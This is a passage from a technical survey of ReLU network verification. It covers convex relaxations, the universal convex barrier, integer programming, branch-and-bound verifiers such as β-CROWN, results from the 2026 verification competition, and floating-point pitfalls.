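Chiu and colleagues avoid solving large SDPs. Like SDP-CROWN, their method is designed for inputs in a Euclidean ball and uses the semidefinite relaxation to derive linear bounds for back-substitution. An affine map turns the ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted. SDP-CROWN encloses it in an ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes, which can be much larger. For example, the pre-activations x₁ + 0.1x₂ and x₁ − 0.1x₂ turn the unit disc into a thin tilted ellipse, which SDP-CROWN encloses in a disc ten times as wide in the ellipse's narrow direction. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted ellipsoid itself, much as the multivariate relaxation keeps a neuron's inputs instead of only the range of their weighted sum.

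Chiu and colleagues write the ReLU as h = ½(a + r) with r = |a|, then bound r below by |a| and above by the straight line through the end points of the graph of |a|. These linear constraints are the triangle relaxation in other variables. Adding r² ≤ a² makes the description exact. The SDP keeps the linear constraints and relaxes only this inequality, so it is always at least as tight as the triangle relaxation with the same pre-activation bounds.

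To prove a bound, the method must show that a dense matrix built from the layer's weights is positive semidefinite. It optimises a rescaling of the matrix and checks that each diagonal entry is then at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition is stronger than positive semidefiniteness but takes less computation to check. In convolutional layers most of these entries are zero, which further reduces the computation on a GPU. The resulting bounds are less precise than the SDP's, but setting the new multipliers to zero still recovers the triangle relaxation's linear bounds.

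The table shows the share of images certified on networks whose training did not limit their Lipschitz constants. "Branching" means branch-and-bound run for at most 150 seconds per image, and the upper limit comes from an attack.

| Network and Euclidean radius | α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Affine images | Affine images with branching | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training, 0.15 | 3% | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
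| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training, 8/255 | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 0.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Without branching, the method certified more images on each of these networks than β-CROWN and BICCOS, which both branch. It averaged between 4 and 25 seconds per image. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, where SDP-CROWN's ellipsoids are already nearly tight, the gain over SDP-CROWN was 2 to 11.5 percentage points.

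Affine images account for only part of the improvement. SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN, while the new method optimises them freely. This change alone tightened the bounds in a separate test. On the networks in the table, which have fewer than 6,300 ReLUs each, Chiu and colleagues applied the affine-image constraint only to the first layer. The theory also covers boxes, but all the experiments use Euclidean balls, so they don't show whether the method would beat k-ReLU or OptC2V on the box-shaped input sets used to test those verifiers.

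## Limits that hold for every convex relaxation

Joint relaxations overcome the single-neuron barrier, which raises the question of whether a strong enough convex relaxation could give the exact output range of every ReLU network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Multi-Neuron Unleashes Expressivity of ReLU Networks Under Convex Relaxation*, reported that joint relaxations of single layers can. They reversed this conclusion in the version published at ICLR 2026 under a new title. There they prove that, even with unlimited computation, these relaxations cannot give the exact range for some networks, and neither can relaxations that link several layers but not the whole network. They call this limit the universal convex barrier. They have also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

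### The strongest layerwise relaxation

A layerwise relaxation links only adjacent layers, and here an affine map and the ReLUs after it count as two layers. The strongest relaxation of this kind starts with the input polytope as its current set S and repeats three steps for each layer g:

1. Form the graph of g over S, which is the set of all pairs (v, g(v)) with v in S.
2. Take the convex hull of this graph and add the inequalities that describe it.
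3. Use the outputs that occur in the hull as the set S for the next layer.

Convex relaxation introduces no error at an affine layer, because the layer's graph over a convex set is convex, but relaxing a ReLU layer can add points that no input produces.

This is the ideal case of k-ReLU, where all of a layer's ReLUs are in one group. It is infeasible to compute for large layers. The joint constraints that k-ReLU and PRIMA compute in practice are looser, so the limits of the ideal case apply to them too.

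The joint relaxation is exact for any network with one hidden layer, because only an affine map follows the convex hull. For the example network it returns [0, 4]. Baader and colleagues used the same fact to show that joint relaxations can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one variable. The universal barrier therefore requires at least two hidden layers, one more than the single-neuron barrier.

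### A path with a missing point

The counterexample of Mao and colleagues has a single input t in [−1, 1]. Its first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(t + 1),  u₂ = ReLU(t).

As t increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another to (2, 1). The convex hull of this path is the filled triangle with those three corners. It contains (1, 0.5), the midpoint of the path's endpoints, but no input produces this point, because u₁ = 1 only at t = 0, where u₂ = 0.

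The remaining layers compute

y = 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value. This function is zero only at the missing point.

| Input t | (u₁, u₂) | y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 0) | 3 |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 3 |
| None | (1, 0.5) | 0 |

The true output range is [1, 3], but the strongest layerwise relaxation returns [0, 3].

The two-input network from the first section, whose first layer never produces (1, 1), gives a similar example. The function |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| is at least 1 on the layer's reachable set and 0 at (1, 1).

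### Why later layers cannot remove the point

The constraints for later layers must hold for every point of the set S that those layers receive, including points that no input produces. Running the remaining layers on any point of S therefore gives values that satisfy all the later constraints, so these constraints cannot exclude the point.

In the counterexample, the following values satisfy every constraint: t = 0, pre-activations (1, 0), first-layer outputs (1, 0.5), zero for all four ReLUs in the second hidden layer, and y = 0. Only the first-layer outputs are inconsistent with their inputs, since ReLU maps (1, 0) to (1, 0). The convex hull allows (1, 0.5) because the pre-activations and outputs are both midpoints of their true values at t = −1 and t = 1.

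The same argument works for any network split into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂. The relaxation's lower bound is at most the minimum of f₂ over the convex hull of f₁(X), and its upper bound is at least the maximum over that hull. The bounds are therefore inexact whenever f₂ takes a more extreme value somewhere in the hull than anywhere in f₁(X).

A single extra inequality would repair the counterexample. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(u₁ − 1), which equals ReLU(t) and therefore u₂. Given ReLU(u₁ − 1) ≥ u₂, the bound follows at once:

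y ≥ 2u₂ + 2(0.5 − u₂) = 1.

This inequality has a form that a layerwise relaxation allows, since it involves only the second hidden layer's pre-activations and outputs. But it is false at (1, 0.5), a point in the set that the layer receives, where the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.5. Proving it for the true values requires going back to t.

Such a network exists for any input polytope with more than one point, because an affine map can first project the polytope onto [−1, 1]. The error can also be arbitrarily large, since multiplying the last layer's weights by T makes the true minimum T but leaves the computed minimum at 0.

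### Relative error

Larger weights also widen the true range. It becomes [T, 3T] and the computed range becomes [0, 3T], so the computed range is always 1.5 times as wide as the true one. A large absolute error of this kind is therefore a poor indication of how useful the bounds are.

Mao and colleagues prove separately that the ratio of the two widths can be arbitrarily large. Their proof uses a different bent path, (ReLU(t), ReLU(1 − t)), and the product u₁(u₁ + u₂ − 1), which is zero on the path and positive inside its hull. A product is not piecewise linear, so they approximate it with a ReLU network. A simpler network on the same path also works:

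ReLU(t) − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − t)).

The innermost ReLU equals 1 − t for every t in [−1, 1], so this is the network ReLU(t) − ReLU(t) from earlier sections with the second copy moved one layer deeper, and its output is always 0. 2-ReLU gives the exact range when both copies are in the same layer, but when they are in different layers, even the strongest layerwise relaxation returns [0, 0.5]. This happens because the hull of the path contains (0.5, 1), the midpoint of (0, 2) and (1, 0). Adding 0.001t to the output gives a true range of width 0.002, but the computed upper bound is still at least 0.5.

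### Relaxations that span several layers

A relaxation can let constraints span more layers by taking the exact hull over every window of r consecutive layers. A window of five gives the exact range for the counterexample because it covers all five layers. However, Mao and colleagues prove that for any fixed fraction below 100%, such as 90%, there are networks for which windows covering that fraction of the layers do not give the exact range.

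The proof inserts identity layers, which copy their inputs unchanged, between the two parts of the counterexample, so the padded network computes the same function. If the padding is at least as long as the window, a window that begins in the first part ends inside the padding. A window that reaches the second part begins inside the padding, where the only values are copies of u₁ and u₂. No window contains both t and the second hidden layer, so the relaxation still cannot exclude the missing point.

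The padding has to grow with the fraction. Their formula gives these sizes for the counterexample:

| Share of layers in one window | Total layers | Layers in one window | Identity layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 90% | 60 | 54 | 55 |
| 99% | 600 | 594 | 595 |

These networks are artificial. A verifier that first removed redundant layers would reduce each network to its original five layers, and the proof doesn't cover such a verifier. The layerwise counterexample is more troubling in practice because it needs only two small hidden layers and no padding.

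### Sigmoid, tanh and other activations

The layerwise result holds for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial. Networks with such activations can approximate any continuous function, including the bent path. A close enough approximation of that path still has a nonconvex image. More layers can then approximate a multiple of the distance to a point missing from that image, which creates the same kind of error.

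Counterexamples are harder to build for windows of several layers, because a tanh layer distorts its inputs and cannot serve as an exact identity layer. Mao and colleagues instead preserve only three points. Multiplying tanh by 1/tanh(1), about 1.313, gives a function that maps −1, 0 and 1 to themselves and moves all other values. An affine map places two reachable points at −1 and 1 in every coordinate, with the missing point between them at 0. The missing point then remains the midpoint after any number of layers. No reachable point is mapped to it, because tanh never maps two different inputs to the same output.

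This construction requires a one-to-one activation function whose value at the midpoint of some interval equals the average of its values at the two ends. Sigmoid, tanh, arctangent and softsign qualify, but GELU and Swish decrease before they increase and so are not one-to-one. On their conference poster, Mao and colleagues state the universal barrier for every non-polynomial activation, which is broader than the latest proofs establish for windows of several layers.

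### Convex programs for the whole network

These limits do not hold for literally every convex relaxation, because the convex hull of any network's entire input-output graph gives that network's exact range. The theorem shows that no window of fixed size, or of a fixed fraction less than the whole network, gives the exact range for all networks.

Computing the whole hull is as hard as the original problem. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) describes another exact convex formulation, due to Brown and colleagues. It starts from the quadratic form of the ReLU that semidefinite relaxations use, and collects all products of the neurons' non-negative quantities h and h − a in one matrix. This matrix must have the form BBᵀ, where B has no negative entries. The set of such matrices is convex, but even testing whether a matrix belongs to this set is NP-hard.

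A tractable relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. This relaxation includes the product constraints, such as h₁(h₂ − x) ≥ 0, that made the semidefinite bound exact for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), and also applies them to ReLUs in different layers. In the bent-path network, these constraints force ReLU(u₁ − 1) to equal u₂, so the lower bound becomes 1, the true minimum.

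The universal barrier does not cover this relaxation, because its matrix spans all layers, but complexity theory still limits it. A relaxation of this size that was exact on every network would imply P = NP, because solvers can approximate semidefinite programs in polynomial time and the output-range problem is NP-hard. On small networks, the relaxation is usually exact. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues made it faster by searching only among low-rank matrices, so that running time grew linearly with network size instead of cubically. That search is not convex, so its result counts as a sound bound only after a separate calculation confirms that it is the global optimum.

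### Clipping the output

Mao and colleagues also prove that one can change any network, without changing the function it computes on the input set, so that the strongest layerwise relaxation becomes exact. Let m and n be the true minimum and maximum of an output y. The construction appends

c(y) = m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n),

which leaves every value between m and n unchanged and clips all others to the nearer end.

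The pre-activations of the two new ReLUs differ by n − m for every y, so their outputs differ by at least 0 and at most n − m. These bounds are linear inequalities that hold on the layer's whole graph, so they also hold on its convex hull. The final output therefore lies in [m, n], however loose the bounds on y were. Thus, for every continuous piecewise linear function and every input polytope, some network represents the function with exact bounds.

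The construction uses m and n, which are the answer that the verifier is looking for. To apply the result to the original network, one would have to show that clipping never changes its output, and that is the original problem again. The example network makes this plain. Interval propagation bounds its output y by [0, 6]. Appending a slightly different clip,

4 − ReLU(4 − ReLU(y)),

turns this into exactly [0, 4]. But the calculation would give the same bound if the original output could reach 6, so it does not prove y ≤ 4.

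The nested clip also weakens a comparison by Mao and colleagues. They say that single-neuron relaxations cannot give exact bounds for every piecewise linear function, citing the theorem of Baader and colleagues about the maximum of two numbers. But that theorem applies when the bounds must be exact on every box, and for one chosen input set the nested clip makes even interval bounds exact. Joint relaxations do have an advantage under the stricter requirement, because the natural network for the maximum has one hidden layer, so the strongest layerwise relaxation is exact for it on every box.

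The poster sketches a different construction that copies the inputs into every layer so that they are available to the last layer. This works if the relaxation can use the hull of the network's true values, but fails if each layer can use only the set it receives, as the bent path shows. In that example, u₁ = t + 1, so the first hidden layer already contains a copy of the input, but the missing point still survives.

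### Splitting the input into parts

Exact bounds are also possible without changing the network. Suppose the input set is divided into convex polytopes whose images stay convex after every layer. Taking the convex hull then adds no points, so the strongest layerwise relaxation is exact on each polytope. The smallest lower bound and largest upper bound over all the polytopes give the exact output range.

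In the bent-path network, cutting the input at t = 0 is enough. Each half of the path is a straight segment, and the relaxation returns [1, 3] for both halves. For t in [0, 1], the values of the second hidden layer still form a bent path, but this does not loosen the bounds because only an affine map follows. Making every ReLU stable would require dividing the input into three parts, with cuts at 0 and 0.5.

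To compare relaxations in general, Mao and colleagues define partition complexity. A procedure splits a problem at unstable ReLUs, one at a time, until the relaxation is guaranteed to be exact on each part. The partition complexity is the largest number of final parts over all possible orders of splitting. They prove that this number is never higher for the strongest layerwise relaxation than for a single-neuron relaxation. Once every ReLU is stable, the network is affine and all images are convex, so the joint relaxation can always stop by then and sometimes earlier. (The poster calls its number strictly smaller, but both numbers are 1 if all ReLUs are stable from the start.)

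The difference can be exponential. A network can compute the maximum of d numbers in [0, 1] with d − 1 unstable ReLUs by taking the maximum of the first two numbers, comparing the result with the third, and so on. Splitting one ReLU into its two cases decides one comparison, and each case still leaves the maximum of d − 1 numbers to compute. Single-neuron bounds are still inexact for that smaller problem, so the splitting continues until there are 2^(d−1) parts, which is 512 for ten inputs and more than 500 million for thirty.

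The joint relaxation needs only one part. It bounds the maximum of the first two inputs exactly by [0, 1]. This maximum varies independently of the remaining inputs, so the same argument applies at the next step. A weaker relaxation is also enough, one that takes the hull of one ReLU's output together with all the pre-activations in its layer. The number of constraints then grows only linearly with d.

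These counts depend on the stopping rule. The single-neuron procedure in the comparison continues until every ReLU is stable, because a relaxation normally returns a bound without showing whether the network attains it. A practical verifier stops as soon as its bound proves the property. For two inputs, for example, the triangle bound of 1.5 proves without any splitting that the maximum is below 2.

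Mao and colleagues acknowledge that using fewer parts does not always reduce computation either, since each part takes longer with a joint relaxation. Finding parts whose images stay convex can also take a lot of computation, and the paper leaves a practical algorithm to future work.

### Whether "single-neuron barrier" is a misnomer

Mao and colleagues call the name "single-neuron barrier" a misnomer, because inexact bounds affect joint relaxations too. In the title of *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier*, however, Singh and colleagues present k-ReLU as getting past the barrier. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues similarly describe their multivariate relaxation as "significantly stronger" than the usual one.

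These statements are compatible because they answer different questions. Mao and colleagues ask whether a relaxation is exact on all networks, and no layerwise relaxation is. The other two papers concern precision on particular networks. Salman and colleagues use "barrier" to mean the best bound that triangles can give for a particular network and input set. Both 2-ReLU and the multivariate relaxation improve on that bound for the example network. The old name suits this bound because it depends on relaxing each ReLU separately.

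The universal barrier also does not predict how much precision a joint relaxation adds on a trained network, and this gain varies widely. The gain on the robustly trained MNIST network was marginal according to the conference's meta-review of Singh and colleagues, whereas PRIMA's joint constraints helped much more on an MNIST network with ordinary training.

On their poster, Mao and colleagues conclude that the barrier is a reason not to give up speed for more precision than current methods offer. The theorem only weakly supports this advice, because its networks are built to make the relaxation fail, and the paper does not measure how often trained networks take their extreme values at missing points. A robustness certificate also needs only a bound with the right sign, not an exact one. The theorem does show that no verifier can settle every verification problem with a layerwise relaxation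 alone. A verifier that settles them all has to combine the relaxation with something else, such as splitting the problem into cases.

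## Exact output ranges by integer programming and branch-and-bound

Splitting a problem by the signs of its unstable ReLUs eventually makes every relaxation exact, but the number of sign patterns can grow exponentially. Exact methods therefore try to settle large groups of patterns at once. Early verifiers used a general integer-programming solver for this search, whereas the strongest current ones run their own search on a GPU.

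### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable ReLU with pre-activation a in [l, u], add a variable z that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ uz,  h ≤ a − l(1 − z),  z ∈ {0, 1}.

If z = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ a, so h = a and a ≥ 0. If z = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and a ≤ 0. Maximising and minimising the output subject to these constraints gives the exact output range.

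Now let z be any number between 0 and 1. The two upper inequalities then require

h/u ≤ z ≤ 1 − (h − a)/|l|.

A suitable z exists exactly when h/u + (h − a)/|l| ≤ 1, which rearranges to h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l). This bound is the upper edge of the triangle, so relaxing the binary variables gives the triangle program. In the example network, the relaxed program reaches its false maximum of 5 with z₂ = 1 and z₁ = ½, and the fractional value identifies the ReLU whose relaxed output is wrong.

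Many formulations replace both u and |l| with a single large constant M. The integer solutions stay the same as long as M is at least as large as both, but the relaxation's upper line becomes h ≤ (a + M)/2. With M = 1,000, the relaxation allows an output of 500 at a = 0. This hardly helps the solver, so good pre-activation bounds matter for exact methods too.

### Early results with integer programming

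Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used the encoding with a constant M to decide whether a network can produce an output in a given set. They added linear constraints for the input and output sets and proved that the resulting program has a solution exactly when some allowed input produces such an output. The solver therefore either returns such an input or proves that none exists.

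In one test, Lomuscio and Maganti checked a controller with 48 ReLUs that balances a pole on a cart. They required its score for pushing right to exceed its score for pushing left by at least 10 in certain states near the left end of the track. The solver found a violation in 0.04 seconds. They describe this as a push in the wrong direction, but the violation by itself shows only that the margin was below 10. The slowest control problem, for a network with 232 ReLUs, took 47 seconds. They also tested the last layers of an MNIST classifier, with 128 ReLUs, but only to find an input that produces an output they already knew was possible.

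Dutta and colleagues computed whole output ranges with a tool called Sherlock, which avoids solving one large optimisation problem. To find a maximum, it alternates between two kinds of search:

1. Local search starts from an input and follows the gradient. The network is affine on the region where no ReLU changes state, so a linear program finds the best point in that region, and the search continues from there.
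2. When local search stops improving at some value v, an integer program asks whether any input gives at least v + δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance.
3. If such an input exists, local search resumes from it. Otherwise v + δ is a sound upper bound, and it exceeds the true maximum by at most δ.

Suppose Sherlock starts at (−0.5, 0) in the example network. Both ReLUs are inactive there, so the gradient is zero and local search stops immediately at y = 0. The integer program then finds an input with y ≥ δ, from which local search climbs to 4 at (1, −1). A final integer program shows that no input reaches 4 + δ. With Dutta and colleagues' tolerance of δ = 0.001, this proves y ≤ 4.001 but does not prove y ≤ 4.

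They compared Sherlock with Reluplex, an exact verifier from the same year, on 100 random networks of each kind, with a limit of 20 minutes per network. On networks with five inputs, eight hidden layers of ten neurons and half the weights set to zero, Sherlock solved 64 and Reluplex 12. Neither solved any of the networks with five layers of 50 neurons and the same share of zero weights. The comparison puts Reluplex at a disadvantage because it answers yes-or-no questions, so it had to find each range by repeated bisection. Many of its runs also ended in an error before the time limit.

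Trained networks could be easier to analyze. Sherlock computed an output range of [−2.688, 3.003] for a controller with 500 hidden neurons. It took just under ten minutes on the largest of these networks, which had 1,500 neurons in six layers of 250. These results were respectable in 2017, but the networks were small.

### Why exact verification is hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network's output can cross a threshold is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given the right sign pattern, a single linear program can confirm that the output crosses the threshold. Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness with Reluplex in 2017. Sälzer and Lange later repaired its flaws and showed that the problem remains NP-hard with only one hidden layer.

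One can see why by encoding 3-SAT, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. Represent each logical variable by an input in [0, 1], with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "p or not q or r", add the term

ReLU(q − p − r),

which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To penalise fractional inputs, add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x. This is 0 at both ends of the interval and positive in between. The minimum of the total is 0 exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A method that computed every output range quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly. The strongest layerwise relaxation is exact for networks with one hidden layer, so computing its bounds is NP-hard as well.

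*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that random changes to a network's weights do not remove the difficulty of exact verification. NP-hardness alone does not show this, because it concerns only the worst case and hard networks could still be rare coincidences.

Some more precise lower bounds rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) used it to show that a known algorithm for deciding whether a network's output can be positive is close to optimal. For a network with ℓ layers and d inputs, the algorithm's running time is roughly the length of the network's description raised to the power (ℓ − 1)d. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm for this problem can have an exponent that grows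 more slowly than (ℓ + d)².

In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the results derived from it may still be true, but they have lost their support. NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, so it still stands. The new 3-SAT algorithm will not speed up verification, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

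### Splitting one ReLU at a time

Branch-and-bound starts by bounding the whole problem with a relaxation. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one where the ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. It bounds each subproblem, discards those where the bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. Integer-programming solvers split on binary variables in the same way, but they compute bounds with linear programs, which neural network verifiers usually replace with faster back-substitution.

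In the example network, the triangle relaxation gives y ≤ 5. Splitting on the sign of a₁ gives two cases:

- If a₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, and y = 2h₂ ≤ a₂ + 2 ≤ 4.
- If a₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = a₁, and y ≤ a₁ + a₂ + 2 = 2x₁ + 2 ≤ 4.

Both bounds are 4, so a single split proves the property. Each case still uses the triangle for the second ReLU.

Splitting on a₂ instead would not have been enough. If a₂ ≤ 0, then y = h₁, which is at most 2. But if a₂ ≥ 0, the bound is

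y ≤ ½a₁ + 1 + 2a₂ = 1 + 2.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ ≤ 5,

which is no better than before, because the whole error came from the first ReLU. A verifier must therefore choose its splits well. Branching heuristics estimate how much each split would tighten the output bound, and a poor choice can double the remaining work without improving anything.

This search always ends because the linear program is exact once every ReLU has a fixed sign, but the number of cases (the partition complexity) can be exponential. Dividing the input square into boxes, by contrast, never proved y ≤ 4. Input splitting can still be faster when a network has few inputs and many neurons. Some methods use a Lipschitz constant to bound the output on each box.

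### β-CROWN

Fixing a ReLU's sign also restricts the inputs, and plain back-substitution ignores this restriction. In the case a₁ ≥ 0, replacing h₁ with a₁ and using h₂ ≥ 0 gives the lower bound y ≥ a₁ = x₁ + x₂. The minimum of this bound over the input box is −2, at (−1, −1). But a₁ = −2 at that input, so the input belongs to the case a₁ < 0.

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives each split constraint a weight β ≥ 0. Since a₁ is never negative in this case, subtracting βa₁ can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound stays sound:

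y ≥ a₁ − βa₁ = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂).

With β = 1 the bound is 0, the true minimum. β-CROWN uses gradient steps to find good weights, along with the slopes that α-CROWN already optimises. For fixed pre-activation bounds, the best weights and slopes give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split constraints. The method can process many subproblems at once on a GPU, and it can stop at any time because every non-negative β gives a sound bound.

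This speed is a large part of β-CROWN's advantage. Tighter bounds leave a verifier with fewer subproblems to examine, but they take longer to compute. In tests by De Palma and colleagues, the tightest bounds did not give the shortest total verification time.

### Joint constraints inside the search

Any valid inequality can enter back-substitution in the same way as a split constraint. MN-BaB, which Ferrari and colleagues published in 2022, does this with joint constraints like those of PRIMA. The joint constraint for the example network says that 2 − 2h₁ − 2h₂ + a₁ + a₂ is never negative, so adding it to y gives an upper bound:

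y ≤ h₁ + 2h₂ + (2 − 2h₁ − 2h₂ + a₁ + a₂)

 = 2 − h₁ + 2x₁ ≤ 4.

The constraint has a weight of 1 here, and no split is needed. On larger networks, joint constraints usually leave some subproblems unproved, but they reduce the number of splits. MN-BaB finds the weights on a GPU, so it avoids the linear programs that slowed PRIMA down.

GCP-CROWN, also from 2022, extends the method to general cutting planes. A cutting plane is an inequality that excludes part of a relaxation without excluding any solution of the integer program. It can link neurons in any layers and include the binary variables z. GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from an integer-programming solver and uses them in bound propagation on the GPU.

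The universal convex barrier does not apply to such cuts, because the solver can derive them from the integer program for the whole network. For example, the inequality that repaired the bent-path network would be a valid cut. The method depends on the solver finding useful cuts quickly, which becomes difficult as networks grow.

BICCOS (2024) takes cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for the subproblem with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 1. Any counterexample must then differ from this pattern in at least one place, so it satisfies

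z₁ − z₂ + z₃ ≤ 1.

The inequality excludes only one of the eight sign patterns for these ReLUs, the one already proved. But it also excludes fractional values of z, so it can tighten the relaxation in other parts of the search. An inequality with fewer variables excludes more patterns, so BICCOS tries to drop splits that the proof did not need. Such a cut holds for every counterexample, which is enough for proving that there are none, but unlike a joint constraint, it need not hold for every run of the network.

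### Smaller boxes and fewer binary variables

A linear bound on the output can also show which inputs still need checking. Back-substitution on the example network gave y ≤ 3 + 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so an input with y > 4 must satisfy 3x₁ − x₂ > 2. Since x₂ is at least −1, x₁ must be greater than 1/3, and the verifier can discard two thirds of the input square. On the remaining box, both pre-activations lie in [−2/3, 2], and the upper bound on y falls from 5 to 4.5.

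*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) adds this operation to branch-and-bound. It can also apply the linear inequality directly when it recomputes pre-activation bounds, which is more precise than shrinking the box. In the example, this makes the second ReLU stable. Ehlers's linear programs did the same, but *Clip-and-Verify* uses a specialised GPU calculation instead. The split constraints provide more such inequalities.

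*SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) instead reduces the number of binary variables. It writes ReLU(a) as ½(a + |a|) and checks the sign of each |a|'s coefficient in the quantity being minimised. If the coefficient is positive, minimisation pushes the variable representing |a| down to its correct value, so linear constraints are enough. A negative coefficient pushes the variable up, so a binary variable is needed to keep it equal to |a|.

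In the example network, minimising y needs no binary variables, so the triangle program already gives the exact minimum. Maximising y needs one for h₁ and one for h₂. If the output were h₁ − h₂ instead, the maximum would need only the variable for h₁, and the minimum only the one for h₂. Each unstable ReLU in the last hidden layer therefore needs a binary variable for only one end of the output range, which halves the layer's total over the two problems. A robustness proof needs only the minimum, so its saving depends on the signs of the weights and may be more or less than half.

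In earlier layers the absolute values appear in the constraints, and each still gets its own binary variable. Xu, Zhang and Du argue that the number of binary variables there cannot be reduced further unless P = NP. This claim can only be about networks in general, since two neurons with the same pre-activation can share a binary variable.

Their verifier, LayerABS, applies the method to each hidden layer in turn, as if it were the last. The tighter pre-activation bounds make some ReLUs in later layers stable, which removes their binary variables. Compared with β-CROWN, LayerABS reduced verification time by up to 66.7% and timeouts by up to 40% across the benchmarks. It did not enter the 2026 competition, where all tools run on hardware of equal cost.

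### The 2026 verification competition

The annual competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so the highest possible total was 2,400. The table shows selected main-track results reported by Ladner and colleagues. Solved problems include proofs and counterexamples, and the last column also counts missing counterexamples.

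| Place | Tool | Score | Problems solved | Proofs | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |

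α,β-CROWN won again and solved 94% of the problems. It combines β-CROWN with the cuts of GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, and it still uses integer programming for smaller networks. Vibecheck, in second place, was new. Its two developers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It combines zonotopes, optimised slopes, integer programming and its own GPU-based branch-and-bound.

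Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much branching adds. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples with an attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Branching does not explain the whole difference, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU and produced results on fewer benchmarks. Some benchmarks also leave out problems that CROWN can prove easily.

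The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to the 138 million of VGG-16, an image classifier whose inputs have 150,528 values. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because the input set determines how many ReLUs are unstable, and some VGG-16 problems allow only one pixel to change. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which encodes logical formulas much as in the construction above, has at most 35,000 parameters per network but can be hard by design. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites the networks in existing problems so that they compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs.

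Exact verification also remains slow for networks trained to be certifiable. For a new benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of all runs timed out, including 14.33% of those on a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255. That network's certified accuracy was 60.28%, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between 60.28% and about 75%.

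### Proofs for real numbers and networks in floating point

A property proved in real arithmetic can fail for the program that runs. For example, suppose a network computes (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000. In real arithmetic the output is x, so we can prove that it is at least 0.5 for all x in [0.5, 1]. But neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so at x = 1 the computer rounds the first sum back to 100 million and outputs 0, which violates the bound. Trained networks rarely have such extreme weights, but rounding can still reverse a result close to the threshold. Different hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order and get a different output. The verifier can also introduce errors if it rounds an upper bound down or a lower bound up.

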